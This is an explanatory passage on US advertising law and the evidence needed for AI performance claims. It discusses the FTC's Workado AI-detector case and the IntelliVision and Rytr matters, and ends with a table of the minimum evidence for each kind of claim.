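Customers who can't run a test of this kind have some protection from advertising law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Since a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn remedy, it has held that an advertiser must have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim before making it. A buyer who reads "98% accurate" assumes somebody measured it. If nobody did, the advertisement is deceptive even if the number turns out to be right.

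In a 1984 policy statement, the FTC listed the factors it weighs in deciding how much evidence is reasonable for an advertising claim, including the type of product and claim, the harm if the claim is false, the cost of getting the evidence and the amount that experts in the field would expect. An advertiser that says "tests prove" must have the tests. By this standard, an accuracy figure for software is hard to justify without measurements, because measuring accuracy costs little.

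Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that guesses whether a person or an AI wrote a text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the company advertised accuracy of over 98% across all types of AI-written text. The FTC alleged that the tool's model had learned to classify only academic writing, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy. The tool was right about 53% of the time on non-academic text.

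An FTC official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss", according to the FTC's announcement. That comparison is fair only if the test mixed human and AI writing, and descriptions of the test differ. The FTC's notice gives the 53% accuracy figure for AI-generated text, while National Law Review quotes the agency as giving it for "general-purpose content". On AI-generated text alone, a program that always answered "AI" would score 100%, so a buyer would also need to know how often the tool labeled human writing as AI. Neither description includes the number of texts tested, but that matters less because a detector that was right 98% of the time would practically never score as low as 53%, even on 20 texts.

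The company may well have scored high on academic text, but the FTC faulted it for advertising a figure for material on which it had no reliable evidence. Engineers make the same objection when a vendor quotes a benchmark that doesn't resemble the customer's work.

Workado settled, so no court examined the evidence. The FTC approved the final order 3–0 in August 2025. According to the FTC's summary, Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of its AI detectors without competent and reliable evidence, must keep that evidence, must email eligible customers about the settlement, and must report on its compliance for several years. CyberScoop quotes a clause that applies the evidence rule to the company's first claim and "each time such representation is made thereafter". A company bound by such wording can't keep quoting an old test after the facts have changed. The proposed order also required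 Workado to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim, but the FTC didn't mention this requirement in its summary of the final order.

A few months before the Workado case, the FTC brought a similar one against IntelliVision, which advertised its face-recognition software as among the most accurate on the market and free of racial and gender bias. In this case the agency could use a shared face-recognition test run by NIST, the US standards institute, and it noted in its complaint that none of the company's programs ranked in the top 100.

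The FTC has also retreated since. In December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, saying the original complaint had not established a violation. That case concerned a tool that could write fake reviews rather than a claim of accuracy, so it doesn't undo the reasoning in Workado. But the cancellation suggests that companies making borderline claims about AI face less risk than they did in 2024.

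It is not clear how much testing is enough. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards for AI performance claims are still developing but will probably require information about how the company trained and tested the model.

The law requires less than engineers expect. A company generally has to have evidence for its claims but doesn't have to publish it, and the law applies mainly to claims that someone could check. The FTC acted against Workado over its claim of 98% accuracy, but calling a system "revolutionary" is too vague for the FTC to test. Engineers can discount the vague claim more heavily than the precise one, even though it carries less legal risk.

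### The least evidence for each kind of claim

The habits of practitioners and regulators imply minimum requirements for each common type of claim, although neither group publishes a list. A claim that a system is faster or cheaper has to account for the whole job. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed usually compared the total time to finish the work with and without the agent, and some agents that took minutes to respond were still ten times as fast as people. Time spent checking the output counts too. If an assistant cuts the time to write a reply from ten minutes to one, but a person needs six minutes to check it, the saving is three minutes.

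Practitioners trust benchmarks least for judging safety. A policy researcher in *More than Marketing* said that tests can compare the risks of two models, but the absolute risk depends on how people will use them. Teams mostly respond by limiting the damage a mistake can do. Pan and colleagues describe agents that can read a company's systems but not change them, agents whose work must first pass checks in an isolated copy of those systems, and releases to employees before customers. In their survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. These limits make failures less harmful but don't show that they are rare, so evidence from a restricted release doesn't carry over once the company lifts the restrictions.

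| Claim | Least evidence | Who works this way |
|---|---|---|
| Better than rivals | Both systems' scores on the same shared test, with the settings stated and a gap too large for luck. Before a purchase, also a win on the buyer's own tasks. | Researchers in *More than Marketing* accept the score alone. Product staff want the second part. |
| New ability | A success rate on the kind of material customers will supply, with experts checking the answers. | Product staff in *More than Marketing*. The FTC applied a similar rule to Workado's accuracy figure. |
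| Faster or cheaper | Total time or cost of the same job, done to the same standard, against the current method and including human checking. | Teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues, for time. |
| Safe to deploy | Tests of the company's own rules, expert review of failures, and a limited release with a person approving risky actions. | Safety staff in *More than Marketing* and teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues. |
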